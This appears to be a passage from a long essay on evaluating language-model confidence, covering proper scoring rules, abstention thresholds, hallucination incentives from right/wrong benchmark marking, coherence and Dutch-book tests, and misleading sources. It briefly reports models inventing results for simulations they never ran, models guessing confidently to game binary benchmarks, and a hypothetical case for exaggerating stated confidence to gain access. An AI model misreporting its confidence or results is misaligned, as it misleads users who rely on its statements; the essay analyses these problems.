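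The agreement also holds only for one statement at a time. Suppose the system's evidence supports 90% confidence in its first answer, but a user will give it access to an archive only if it states at least 95%. Stating 95% worsens its expected Brier score on that answer by 0.0025, but the archive would improve its next hundred answers by far more. Judged by overall expected accuracy, the system should exaggerate. Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, mentions a similar objection by the philosopher Selim Berker, who complains that the usual accuracy-based theories treat rational belief as a gamble in which gains on one bet make up for losses on another.

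Horowitz tries to explain accuracy with fewer assumptions. In her account, a person's credences determine how she may guess when forced to choose between a true claim and a false one, and they are accurate to the extent that these guesses are true. The system that is 90% confident in 1932 would guess "1932" over any claim it considers less than 90% likely, and would be wrong each time the other claim was true. At 60% confidence, it would make fewer of these mistakes. Horowitz argues that a rational person will still expect her own credences to do best by this measure, so the reason she expects them to be accurate may not depend on the Brier score or any other formula.

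### Where the standards part: costs and searches

The two standards don't conflict merely because some errors do more harm than others. The owner of the plaque would lose £2,000 by engraving the wrong date and £20 by calling the archive, so he should skip the call only when the stated confidence is above 99%. If he follows that rule, an honest 90% leads him to call. In the first version of the example he engraved at 90%, so stating 80% had better expected results because it corrected his mistake about when to act. The standards conflict in the same way when software acts at a fixed cutoff chosen without considering the harm from each kind of error.

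Adjusting a confidence figure to suit one reader can mislead another. Suppose the evidence supports 90% confidence in the date 1932, but the system states 80% to encourage caution. A tour guide who mentions only dates that are at least 85% likely would then wrongly leave it out. A system that doesn't know its reader can often do better by giving the supported figure and adding advice in words, such as "90%, but check the archive before engraving anything". This answer matches the evidence and still warns anyone planning to engrave the date.

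The standards can also differ when the system could look something up. Suppose it can consult the archive itself for £20, and the owner will otherwise engrave whatever it suggests. At 90% confidence, the search prevents an expected loss of £200. At 99.5%, the expected loss is only £10, so the search isn't worth its price. The evidence-relative standard accepts a statement of 90% without the search and one near 100% after it, because each fits the evidence the system had when it answered. Only the prospective standard treats failing to search as a fault, and it does so at 90% confidence but not at 99.5%.

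### The abstention rule

Declining to answer is usually cheaper than searching. Give one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A system therefore maximizes its expected score by answering when $p$ is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below.

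| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 90% confidence | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | −3 |

The top row is ordinary exam marking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of marking helps explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair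 answer that contains false statements.

Kalai and colleagues' account of how these errors begin also distinguishes good probabilities from good answers. Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in a model's training text. Giving each date a probability of about 1/365 fits the evidence, but if the model states one of those dates, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. If a correct answer earns one point and wrong answers and abstentions earn zero, guessing still gains 1/365 of a point on average. Any penalty for wrong answers above 1/364 of a point makes abstaining better. Kalai and colleagues prove a related result for models trained only to predict text. If such a model is calibrated in a certain weak sense, and 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear there exactly once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

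Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose that evaluators state the confidence threshold in the question itself, to give the model a basis for deciding whether to answer. (The preprint lists the penalty at $t = 0.75$ as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), calls this an open rubric and tests it on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

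The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on how wrong answers are scored. Under ordinary instructions, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini scores −0.05. Both fall below the zero that a model could get by never answering. When the instructions said to guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

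The researchers then tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This lowered accuracy in all four, by 10 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it raised all four scores when a wrong answer lost a point, whether or not the models were told about the penalty. Telling the models the penalty also helped on its own, because they could adjust to it. Without the method, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told that a wrong answer would lose a point. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they were still answering far too often.

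OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* predicts that models will keep learning to guess as long as the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses. This is plausible, but it depends on how closely developers train and select their models by those scores. The SimpleQA experiment shows which behaviour each marking scheme favours, but not whether a model developed under a different scheme would make fewer false statements to users. Kalai and colleagues also point out that people rarely specify a threshold when they ask a question. The system must then judge the stakes itself. For example, a made-up capacity for a lift does more harm than a made-up meaning for an acronym.

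Even a model that knows the penalty for errors may fail to use its stated confidence when deciding whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) increased the penalty and found that stated confidence hardly changed, which is appropriate because the stakes do not affect whether an answer is right. But the models did not abstain enough as the penalty grew, a failure that a test of stated confidence alone would have missed. Their average scores fell below zero on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of very hard academic questions.

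### Scores built from decisions

Choosing a single threshold for a test is somewhat arbitrary, since users differ in what they can afford to get wrong. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, average over all of them. Their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) imagines users with every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, equally represented, who accept an answer if its stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$. Each user gains or loses points by the abstention rule. Those who reject the answer score 0. Averaging over all the users, including those who reject it, gives

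$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Higher scores are better. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, stating confidence $s$ gives an expected score of $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, which is highest when $s = p$. BAS is therefore a proper score, and for an answer already given, the best confidence to state is again the one the evidence supports. The prospective standard adds an explicit choice of which users' results to count.

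The score penalizes underconfidence lightly and overconfidence heavily. A right answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, one point below the maximum, whereas the logarithmic score would penalize it infinitely. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%.

The 100-answer system from the section on metrics has a BAS of 0.375. It would score 0.400 if it corrected its figures to 80% and 65%, and 0.390 if it always stated 74%. The Brier score ranks these three cases in the same order. But raising the original system's confidence in just one wrong answer from 90% to 99.9999% would lower its BAS to 0.26, while its Brier score would rise only from 0.194 to 0.196 and its ECE from 0.080 to 0.081.

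This sensitivity is deliberate. Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on mathematics, medical and factual questions, and report that models with similar ECE can have very different BAS because of a few extremely overconfident errors. More accurate models usually scored better, but even the strongest were prone to severe overconfidence. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) applies the score to agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. It reports large negative values for both stated confidence and sampling agreement, because both were near their maximum on failed attempts.

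The severity also makes the results depend on how the evaluator handles a stated confidence of 100%. Models often state 100%, but BAS is undefined when such an answer is wrong, so the evaluator has to substitute a slightly lower figure. Each such error scores −5.9 if the substitute is 99.9% and −12.8 if it is 99.9999%, a difference that could change how models compare.

The scale of the points matters as well. If a right answer earned $1-t$ points and a wrong one cost $t$, the threshold for answering would still be $t$, but averaging over the same users would give

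$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,Y - (s-Y)^2\,\big]$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. BAS and the Brier score thus describe the same decisions, but BAS gives ten times as much weight to the user with a threshold of 90%, and a hundred times as much to the user with a threshold of 99%. Neither set of weights comes from data about real users. For uses where safety is critical, Wu and colleagues allow the evaluator to choose other weights, which would suit a hospital that knows roughly what its mistakes cost.

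An earlier proposal, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band et al., 2024), judged whole passages by their effect on readers. It called a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts. By this standard, a hedge such as "I would guess" is good or bad depending on what readers conclude from it.

### Proper scores as training rewards

A score can also shape a model if its developers train on it. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the standard objective is a proper score, the logarithmic score of the next token. This helps explain why models at that stage often have well-calibrated token probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In reinforcement learning,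 a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

A common reward in this later stage gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states, so it doesn't discourage exaggeration. Rewarding the model by the Brier score alone would be worse in another way, because an absurd answer with 0% confidence would get a perfect score.

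Developers can avoid both problems by adding the two together:

$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's probability as its confidence. With confidence stated this way, an answer that is 90% likely to be right earns 0.81 on average, while an absurd answer with no chance of being right earns nothing. Damani and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which Kalai and colleagues cite among attempts to have models express degrees of certainty.

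Not every proper score works here. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an answer that is 50% likely to be right has an expected reward of −0.19 even when the model states 50%. The absurd answer still earns 0, so the model gets a higher expected reward by giving it whenever its best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. The average-user scores in the last section don't have this flaw, because their best expected value always rises with $p$.

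These formulas describe what the reward favours, and training may fall short of it. In the reward, $p$ is the frequency of right answers among the developers' questions, as marked by their answer key. A model trained this way learns a general method for stating confidence, which can have excellent expected results on such questions without fitting the evidence in every case.

### Confidence as expected reliability

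The difference between a good method and a good statement is clearest for systems that sometimes misread their evidence. For example, suppose a system reads contracts and says whether a clause is enforceable, and its internal confidence in each conclusion is 90%. In four cases out of five, it has read the contract properly, and the text justifies that confidence. In the fifth, it has misread something, and the text justifies only 15% confidence in its conclusion. The system can't tell these cases apart. Overall, its conclusions are right 75% of the time.

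Some philosophers think that such a reasoner should be 75% confident. Their view, which they call calibrationism, is that someone's confidence in a conclusion should match how reliable she expects to be, judging by her record or by what she knows about people in her situation. A doctor who has been awake for thirty hours should be less confident in a diagnosis even if her reasoning is perfect, because she knows how often tired doctors make mistakes without noticing.

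The contract system has an expected Brier score of 0.19 if it always states 75%, which is better than the 0.21 it would get by trusting its first impression and always stating 90%. A system that stated exactly what the text supported, either 90% or 15%, would score about 0.10, but the contract system cannot do this. If it were instructed to "state what the evidence supports", it would just state 90% every time.

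The main objection is that calibrationism gives too little weight to the evidence itself. The contract system ends up equally confident in a conclusion that the text strongly supports and in one that the text makes improbable. Under this view, 75% is the right confidence even for a conclusion that rests on a plain misreading, merely because the system usually reads better than that. Calibrationism also requires different levels of confidence from a careful reader and a careless one, even when both read the same contract.

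A calibrationist can reply that the system should base its confidence on its record with the most specific kind of case it has data for. If it errs more often on long contracts, it should state less confidence in its readings of those. This helps only where the system can tell such cases apart, and it could usually correct a misreading that it could recognise. The calibrationist can also reply that a record of past errors is evidence, so the system's total evidence supports 75%. That works well for the tired doctor. It is less convincing when the contract plainly rules out the conclusion, because it is hard to see how a good record could outweigh the text the system was supposed to be reading.

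## Whether fit to the evidence can be measured

Researchers have devised tests that come close to checking what the evidence supported, mostly by controlling the evidence themselves or by comparing a model's answers with one another. These tests weaken one argument for the outcome-based standard, that nobody can check what the evidence supported.

### Problems with a known right probability

Suppose a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and someone draws one without looking. Anyone who accepts this description should give red a probability of 99/197, or about 50.3%. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's output probabilities should match figures like this one, and they also use coins and dice as examples.

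Lovering and colleagues tested twelve models on 165,000 marble problems, 33,600 word problems and 4,500 problems about drawing a whole number at random from a range. Each marble problem stops just before the colour, and the researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to "red" and "blue" as the next word. With 98 blue and 99 red marbles, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

Their score here equals the straight-line distance between the model's pair of probabilities and the correct pair. GPT-4o averaged 0.40 on the marble problems, so its probabilities were off by about 28 percentage points. The twelve models ranged from 0.30 to 0.55. Random numbers scored 0.27, better than every model, and a rule that always gives 70% to the more common colour scored 0.15. GPT-4o-mini's answers also depended on the order of the colours. When a problem listed purple before white, it put most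 of its probability on purple in all 100 cases, whatever the numbers. When white came first, it favoured the more common colour in 99 of 100 cases.

Newer models did no better in a follow-up, Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), which used 10,000 new marble problems per model. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more common colour, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the first one listed. OpenAI provides token probabilities for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only when their reasoning is switched off, so the follow-up doesn't cover how most people use them.

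These experiments measure token probabilities, not stated confidence. A model finishing a story has to write one colour, and a strong preference for the word "red" doesn't show that it would say "99.7%" if asked for the chance of red. It could presumably divide 99 by 197 and answer about 50%. The results are mainly evidence against treating token probabilities as the model's confidence.

### Exact Bayesian answers

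Harder problems can also have an exact answer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, generated five fictional worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six experiments for telling them apart. The model receives the starting probability of each class, the exact distributions that govern the experiments, and the results so far. It must then give a probability for every class. The researchers work out the right probabilities $p_i$ with Bayes' rule and compare them with the model's probabilities $q_i$:

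$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is the expected extra penalty under the logarithmic score, extended to more than two possibilities. If the results support 90% for one class and 10% for another, a model that states 60% and 40% scores 0.23, and only a model that states 90% and 10% scores 0. The formula doesn't use the protein's true class, so a model isn't penalised when the experiments happen to favour the wrong class, or rewarded for an unsupported conclusion that turns out to be right.

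Five open-weight models did badly when they had to answer without reasoning first. After all the experiments, an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments assigned the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points higher than any of the models did. When Filbry and colleagues turned on reasoning in the three models that had it, their answers came very close to the exact one, and most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

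In a harder version, the calculation has no exact formula and requires simulation. Reasoning models correctly identified this requirement, but they either made up results for simulations they had not run or used approximations that were too crude. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and produced probabilities close to the correct ones.

An exact Bayesian answer can also serve as a training target. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* that models trained on the outputs of an optimal Bayesian model behave almost like it, while models trained on the true answers fall short. This may be because the Bayesian output gives the right degree of confidence every time, whereas a true answer shows only what happened in one case. Developers can use this method only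 where they can calculate the Bayesian output.

So fit to the evidence can be measured in these worlds, and some models achieve it. But the models are given the exact reliability of each experiment, whereas the system that read three sources about a bridge had to estimate their reliability.

### Changing the evidence

With ordinary text, an evaluator may not know what a model's confidence should be but may still know whether it should rise or fall. *From Evidence to Belief* tests such changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science questions, trivia and school mathematics. The models answered each question and stated their confidence, first with no supporting passage and then with passages of several kinds. The table gives GPT-3.5's averages on the science questions.

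| Passage in the prompt | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 67% |
| Correct and relevant | 94% | 84% |
| Correct, plus half as many contradicting sentences | 95% | 85% |
| Conflicting with the correct passage | 83% | 57% |
| About a different question | 71% | 53% |
| Right answer reached by a guess or vague memory | 84% | 85% |

The model's confidence rose with a good passage, as it should. Contradicting sentences then made no difference, though they should probably have lowered it. Irrelevant passages lowered confidence by 14 percentage points, when they should have had no effect. Accuracy fell by the same amount, so the model was evidently distracted, and its lower confidence suited its poorer answers. Passages from an entirely different field did less harm.

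The two standards lead to different judgments about the passages based on guesses. The researchers made the guess correct in every passage, but the model had no way of knowing that. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5 was 97% accurate with these passages and stated 82% confidence. It was underconfident judged by outcomes, but its confidence may have been about right given the evidence, since someone's vague memory is a poor reason to be 97% sure.

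The experiment has a weakness as a test of updating, because the model states its confidence in its current answer, which a passage can change. If a false passage leads a model to switch from "1931" to "1932", the passage might justify high confidence in the new answer. High confidence is harder to defend in mathematics, where the model could have checked the working. There, conflicting passages raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

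The researchers also compared pairs of passages that both contained the right answer but differed in strength, for instance because one came from a respected institution and the other from an anonymous post. Stated confidence was higher with the stronger passage, and the difference was statistically significant. This test too checks only the direction of the change, so a model that moved from 90% to 91% would pass even though a good source might justify a much bigger change.

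### Questions on which people disagree

Some questions have no single answer. Suppose 100 people read "A man plays guitar on a stage" and decide whether it follows that he is performing for an audience. Sixty say it does, and forty say it might or might not be true. Test-makers usually take the majority's answer as correct.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that it is a mistake to measure calibration against the majority's answer when people disagree. If every question on a test splits people 60 to 40 and the key uses the majority's answer, a model that always chooses that answer is always marked right. If it states 60% confidence, matching the share of people who chose that answer, it scores as underconfident by 40 percentage points. It would have to state 100% confidence to score as perfectly calibrated, which would hide the disagreement.

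Baan and colleagues propose measures that compare the model with people on each question separately. These measures check whether the model's probability for each answer matches the share of people who chose it, whether the model ranks the answers in the same order as people do, and whether it is as uncertain as they are. The researchers demonstrate the problem on ChaosNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

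A spread of human answers is a good target for predicting what the next person will say, but a poorer guide to what the evidence supports. If 60% of people believe a popular misconception, a well-informed model shouldn't assign it a 60% probability. Restricting the survey to experts helps, but their disagreement might reflect different evidence, different mistakes or, if permissivism is true, different reasonable responses to the same evidence.

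People may also disagree because they are answering different questions. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question as asked, $d$ is one way of reading it and $a$ is an answer. One of their examples asks where "the new fallout game" takes place, and the answer depends on which game the user means. If a model is 95% sure of the setting of each of two games but thinks the user is equally likely to mean either game, it should give each setting about 47%. That figure is low because the question is ambiguous, not because the model knows little about the games.

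Cole and colleagues found that Google's PaLM model could hardly recognise ambiguous questions. The best method identified them with 58% accuracy, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous. Agreement between repeated samples was still the most reliable sign of when to abstain. PaLM is now an old model, but evaluators still can't tell from a spread of answers whether people disagreed about the facts or about what the question meant.

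### Coherence without an answer key

An evaluator can also look for figures that cannot all be right. If a system gives 70% to a claim and 70% to its negation, at least one figure is wrong, whatever the evidence was. Sometimes this reveals miscalibration. If a system does this for a thousand such pairs, exactly half of its statements at 70% are true, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) develops general bounds of this kind that can be computed without an answer key.

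*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured coherence in fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model received sixty days of returns for an unnamed stock and estimated, in separate sessions, the probabilities of fourteen overlapping events on the next trading day. The researchers treated each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens.

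In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. A gambler could buy the first two bets for 0.7833 and sell the third for 0.8167. The payouts would always cancel, leaving a certain profit of 0.0334, or about 0.011 per unit staked. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked turns out to equal the distance from the model's probabilities $p_i$ to the nearest coherent set $q_i$:

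$$\ell(p) = \min_{q \text{ coherent}} \; \max_i \lvert p_i - q_i \rvert$$

This puts a lower bound on how far a model's figures depart from the evidence, without anyone having to decide what sixty days of returns imply about the next day. The probabilities that the evidence supports are coherent, so at least one of the model's figures must differ from the supported figure by $\ell$ or more. The average $\ell$ was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral's worst figure for each stock was therefore off by at least 19.9 percentage points on average.

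Incoherence depends heavily on how the evaluator asks. In GPT-OSS-120B, it rose sharply when a note from the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, and it almost disappeared when a single prompt contained all fourteen events. Filbry and colleagues saw a similar drop in a smaller test of three models, using questions about future events. When they asked the questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets of answers were incoherent for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in thirty for Gemma 4. Agreement within one chat is an easy test, because a model with its earlier answer of 70% in context needs only subtraction to give the negation 30%.

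### CoherenceBench

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) combine coherence tests with measures of calibration and resolution, and check whether confidence stays the same after rewording. They call the set CoherenceBench. They ran their main experiment on a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and smaller versions on nine other models.

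One test adds up the confidence the model gives to its different answers to the same question. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be 1. For stated confidence, the total averaged about 6, because the model was nearly certain of each answer when asked about it. Sampling agreement passes this test automatically, because the shares of samples giving each answer always add up to 1.

Another test uses questions with two steps, such as where the director of a film was born. The model answers the whole question, then answers only the second step after being told who the director was. Matta and colleagues reason that its confidence in the whole should never exceed its confidence in the second step, because the whole includes that step. Confidence measured by sampling agreement broke this rule on 31% of questions. Stated confidence broke it on only 4.9%, but the researchers attribute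 this to the model stating confidence so close to 100% that the two figures could hardly differ.

The 31% is therefore not a finding about stated confidence, and it may not measure incoherent beliefs either. Matta and colleagues acknowledge that sampling agreement may not reflect what the model believes. Some of the violations may also be reasonable, because a coherent reasoner could break the rule when it learns something surprising. A reasoner that is 90% sure a famous person directed the film, and knows where that person was born, will be nearly 90% confident in its answer to the whole question. If it then learns that the director was an obscure person, it should become much less sure of the birthplace.

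Developers can also train models for coherence. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou penalised a model for answers that would let a gambler make a guaranteed profit. This improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did, including on kinds of question not covered in training.

### Why coherence is not enough

An ideal reasoner that matched its evidence on every claim would be coherent, so incoherence shows that at least one of its confidence levels doesn't match the evidence. A limited reasoner can sensibly be incoherent when the logic is hard to work out, as with giving 60% to the claim that 1,022,117 is prime. The relations between the stock events are simple enough that a reasoner's limits don't excuse incoherence about them.

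Coherence doesn't show that a reasoner weighed the evidence correctly. A system could read three sources that date a bridge to 1932, give that date a probability of 5%, and divide the other 95% among other dates. Its probabilities would still be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point about a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Across the fifteen models, the rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while incoherence varied a hundredfold, so a large gain in coherence went with a small gain in accuracy. The link might weaken if developers trained for coherence directly, since a model can become coherent without learning anything about stocks.

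### Consistent updating and predictable revisions

Coherence also restricts how confidence should change. Researchers can ask a model how likely a claim $H$ was before some evidence $E$ arrived, and how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true or false. Bayes' rule then fixes the new confidence:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

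If a model starts at 50% confidence in a claim and rates the evidence as four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, it should end at 80%. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' final confidence with the figure implied in this way to study how far they shift towards what a user wants to hear. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) makes the same comparison for people and two language models. Both models ended up less confident than their own figures implied, though their errors were small and varied less than people's.

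The method works on any topic because the model supplies all the inputs, but this also means the method can't detect bad inputs. If a model gives a misprinted guidebook as much weight as an archive, it can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach the wrong confidence.

A further test concerns revisions that have not happened yet. Averaged over everything a reasoner might learn, its future confidence must equal its present confidence:

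$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(H \mid e) = P(H)$$

Suppose a system is 90% confident that the answer is 1932 and is about to check the archive. It might assign a 90% chance to its confidence rising to 98% and a 10% chance to it falling to 18%. Weighted by those chances, its average confidence after checking is still 90%. If the average were lower, the system should lower its confidence now.

To use this, an evaluator could ask a system many questions and record its confidence in each answer before and after it reads one more source. If its confidence regularly fell from 90% to an average of 80%, she could predict the direction of its next revision, and so could the system. She would have to choose the sources regardless of their content. The helpful passages in *From Evidence to Belief* were sure to raise confidence, but only the researchers knew that in advance. A system that never changed its confidence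 would also pass this test.

A related check is to reorder the evidence, which shouldn't matter when the order carries no information. Filbry and colleagues cite earlier studies in which general-purpose models failed this check by weighting evidence differently depending on where it appeared in the prompt.

### From artificial tasks to open questions

Failures on artificial tasks are more informative than successes. A model that cannot combine experimental results when it knows the reliability of every experiment will probably not do better with guidebooks. Success shows that a model can calculate, but on open questions the harder part is usually deciding what to put into the calculation. In the bridge example, two careful readers who could both pass every test in this section reached 91% and 99.3% from the same three sources because they disagreed about how often such sources copy one another.

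Even failures don't necessarily carry over to other settings. In the protein experiments, the same model can go from badly wrong to nearly exact when it reasons before answering, so results obtained without reasoning are weak evidence about systems that normally use it. Clean prompts may also make a model look better than it would in real use, where questions usually include plenty of contextual detail. When Andrews and Sarkar added the company's name and a real news headline to the stock data, GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent, although it had more information.

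To decide which reader of the three sources was closer, an evaluator would need to know how often local guidebooks copy their dates. She would find out by checking many guidebooks against reliable records, which means counting outcomes. So on open questions, the evidence-relative standard often depends on outcomes too, but only on results already known from similar cases, not on how the claim in question turned out.

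An evaluator could also design an artificial task that requires the same kind of reading as real questions. She could invent a county, write its guidebooks and websites, and decide how often they copy one another. If the model received enough examples to estimate that rate, she could calculate how much confidence the documents support. Her figure would be exact for the invented county, but its relevance to real guidebooks would depend on how well she had imitated them.

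## What a calibration score shows when the model's evidence is misleading

A system can read every guidebook correctly, state the confidence they support, and still get a poor calibration score if the guidebooks are less reliable than they look. Matching confidence to the evidence produces good calibration only under a certain condition, which a short derivation makes clear.

### From fit to the evidence to calibration

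Let $E$ be the information a system has about a question, including the answer it has chosen. Two questions count as having the same $E$ if the system can't tell them apart in any way that bears on whether its answer is right. Let $r(E)$ be the share of answers that are right among test questions with that evidence:

$$r(E) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid E)$$

Suppose the system always states $r(E)$. The answers it gives at confidence $p$ may rest on many kinds of evidence, such as three agreeing websites in one case and a single encyclopedia in another. But each kind is right with frequency $p$, so the whole group is too:

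$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(E) \mid c = p\big] = p$$

A system that states the true frequency of correctness given its evidence is therefore calibrated on that test distribution.

The converse is false. If half the answers given at 70% confidence had $r(E) = 0.95$ and the other half had $r(E) = 0.45$, the group would be perfectly calibrated, even though 70% would be the wrong figure for every answer in it.

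The derivation also uses a frequency, $r(E)$, which the system may have no way of knowing. The evidence-relative standard asks for the probability that the evidence supports, which can be called $s(E)$. If a system always states $s(E)$, its calibration gap at confidence $p$ is

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) - p = \mathbb{E}\big[r(E) - s(E) \mid s(E) = p\big]$$

The gap is zero as long as the differences cancel out, with some evidence a little better than it looks and some a little worse. Isolated misleading cases, like the misprint about the bridge, don't worsen the score. It worsens when evidence is systematically misleading, so that $r(E)$ is below $s(E)$ on average.

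### A hundred questions and one mistaken source

Suppose a system answers 100 questions about when buildings in a county opened, and its evidence supports 90% confidence in each answer. For 30 of the buildings, the evidence traces to one gazetteer, whose compiler misread the parish records and got every date wrong. The system has no evidence of the error. It gets 63 of the other 70 questions right, or 90%, and none of the 30.

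Its overall accuracy is 63%, so if it states 90% throughout, its ECE is $0.90 - 0.63 = 0.27$. Its Brier score is

$$\frac{63 \times 0.01 + 37 \times 0.81}{100} = 0.306$$

If it had stated 63% throughout, its ECE would have been 0 and its Brier score $0.63 \times 0.37 = 0.233$. The difference of 0.073 is 0.27 squared and is entirely reliability error. Neither way of answering separates right answers from wrong ones, so both have a resolution of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

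The table adds a system that states 90% for the 70 buildings and 0% for the 30. The table's last column gives the Brier score that someone with the system's evidence would have expected beforehand.

| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.27 | 0.306 | 0.090 |
| 63% for all | 0 | 0.233 | 0.163 |
| 90% for 70, 0% for 30 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.333 |

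Under the outcome-based standard, stating 63% was better than stating 90%, and stating 0% for the gazetteer's dates was better still. Under the evidence-relative standard, 90% was right for every question. A system that stated 63% with the same evidence would have been underconfident by 27 points each time, even on the 30 questions where its lower figure was closer to the truth. If the aim is a good Brier score, the prospective standard gives the same answer as the evidence-relative one here, because stating 90% had the best expected score. They also match under the abstention rule. With a threshold of 75%, answering at 90% confidence had an expected score of 0.6 points per question, though the system lost 0.48 points per question.

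The ECE of 0.27 describes the record correctly but is a poor guide to how the system handled its evidence. It equals 0.9 times the share of questions that rest on the gazetteer. If that share had been 10% instead of 30%, the same system would have had an ECE of 0.09. An evaluator who knows about the gazetteer can learn more by scoring those questions separately from the rest. She would find perfect calibration on 70 questions and complete failure on the other 30, and could trace the failure to a single book.

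### If the failure rate was knowable

Stating 90% is defensible only if the system had no reason to doubt its sources. Suppose checks in similar counties had shown that about three dates in ten go back to a bad gazetteer, and that the system had this figure but couldn't tell which dates were affected. Its evidence would then have supported a confidence of $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$, and 63% would be better than 90% by all three standards. The poor calibration score would reflect a real fault, because the system ignored what it knew about its sources.

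A system usually also has access to each date's source. Suppose it has data showing that half of all such gazetteers are wrong throughout, and that dates from the others are right 90% of the time. Its evidence supports 45% confidence for the 30 dates and 90% for the rest. If it states these figures, its ECE is 0.135, because this gazetteer turned out to be one of the bad ones, and its Brier score is 0.124. A system that stated 63% for every date would still have an ECE of 0, but its Brier score would be 0.233, nearly twice as high. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would prefer the system that ignored its sources.

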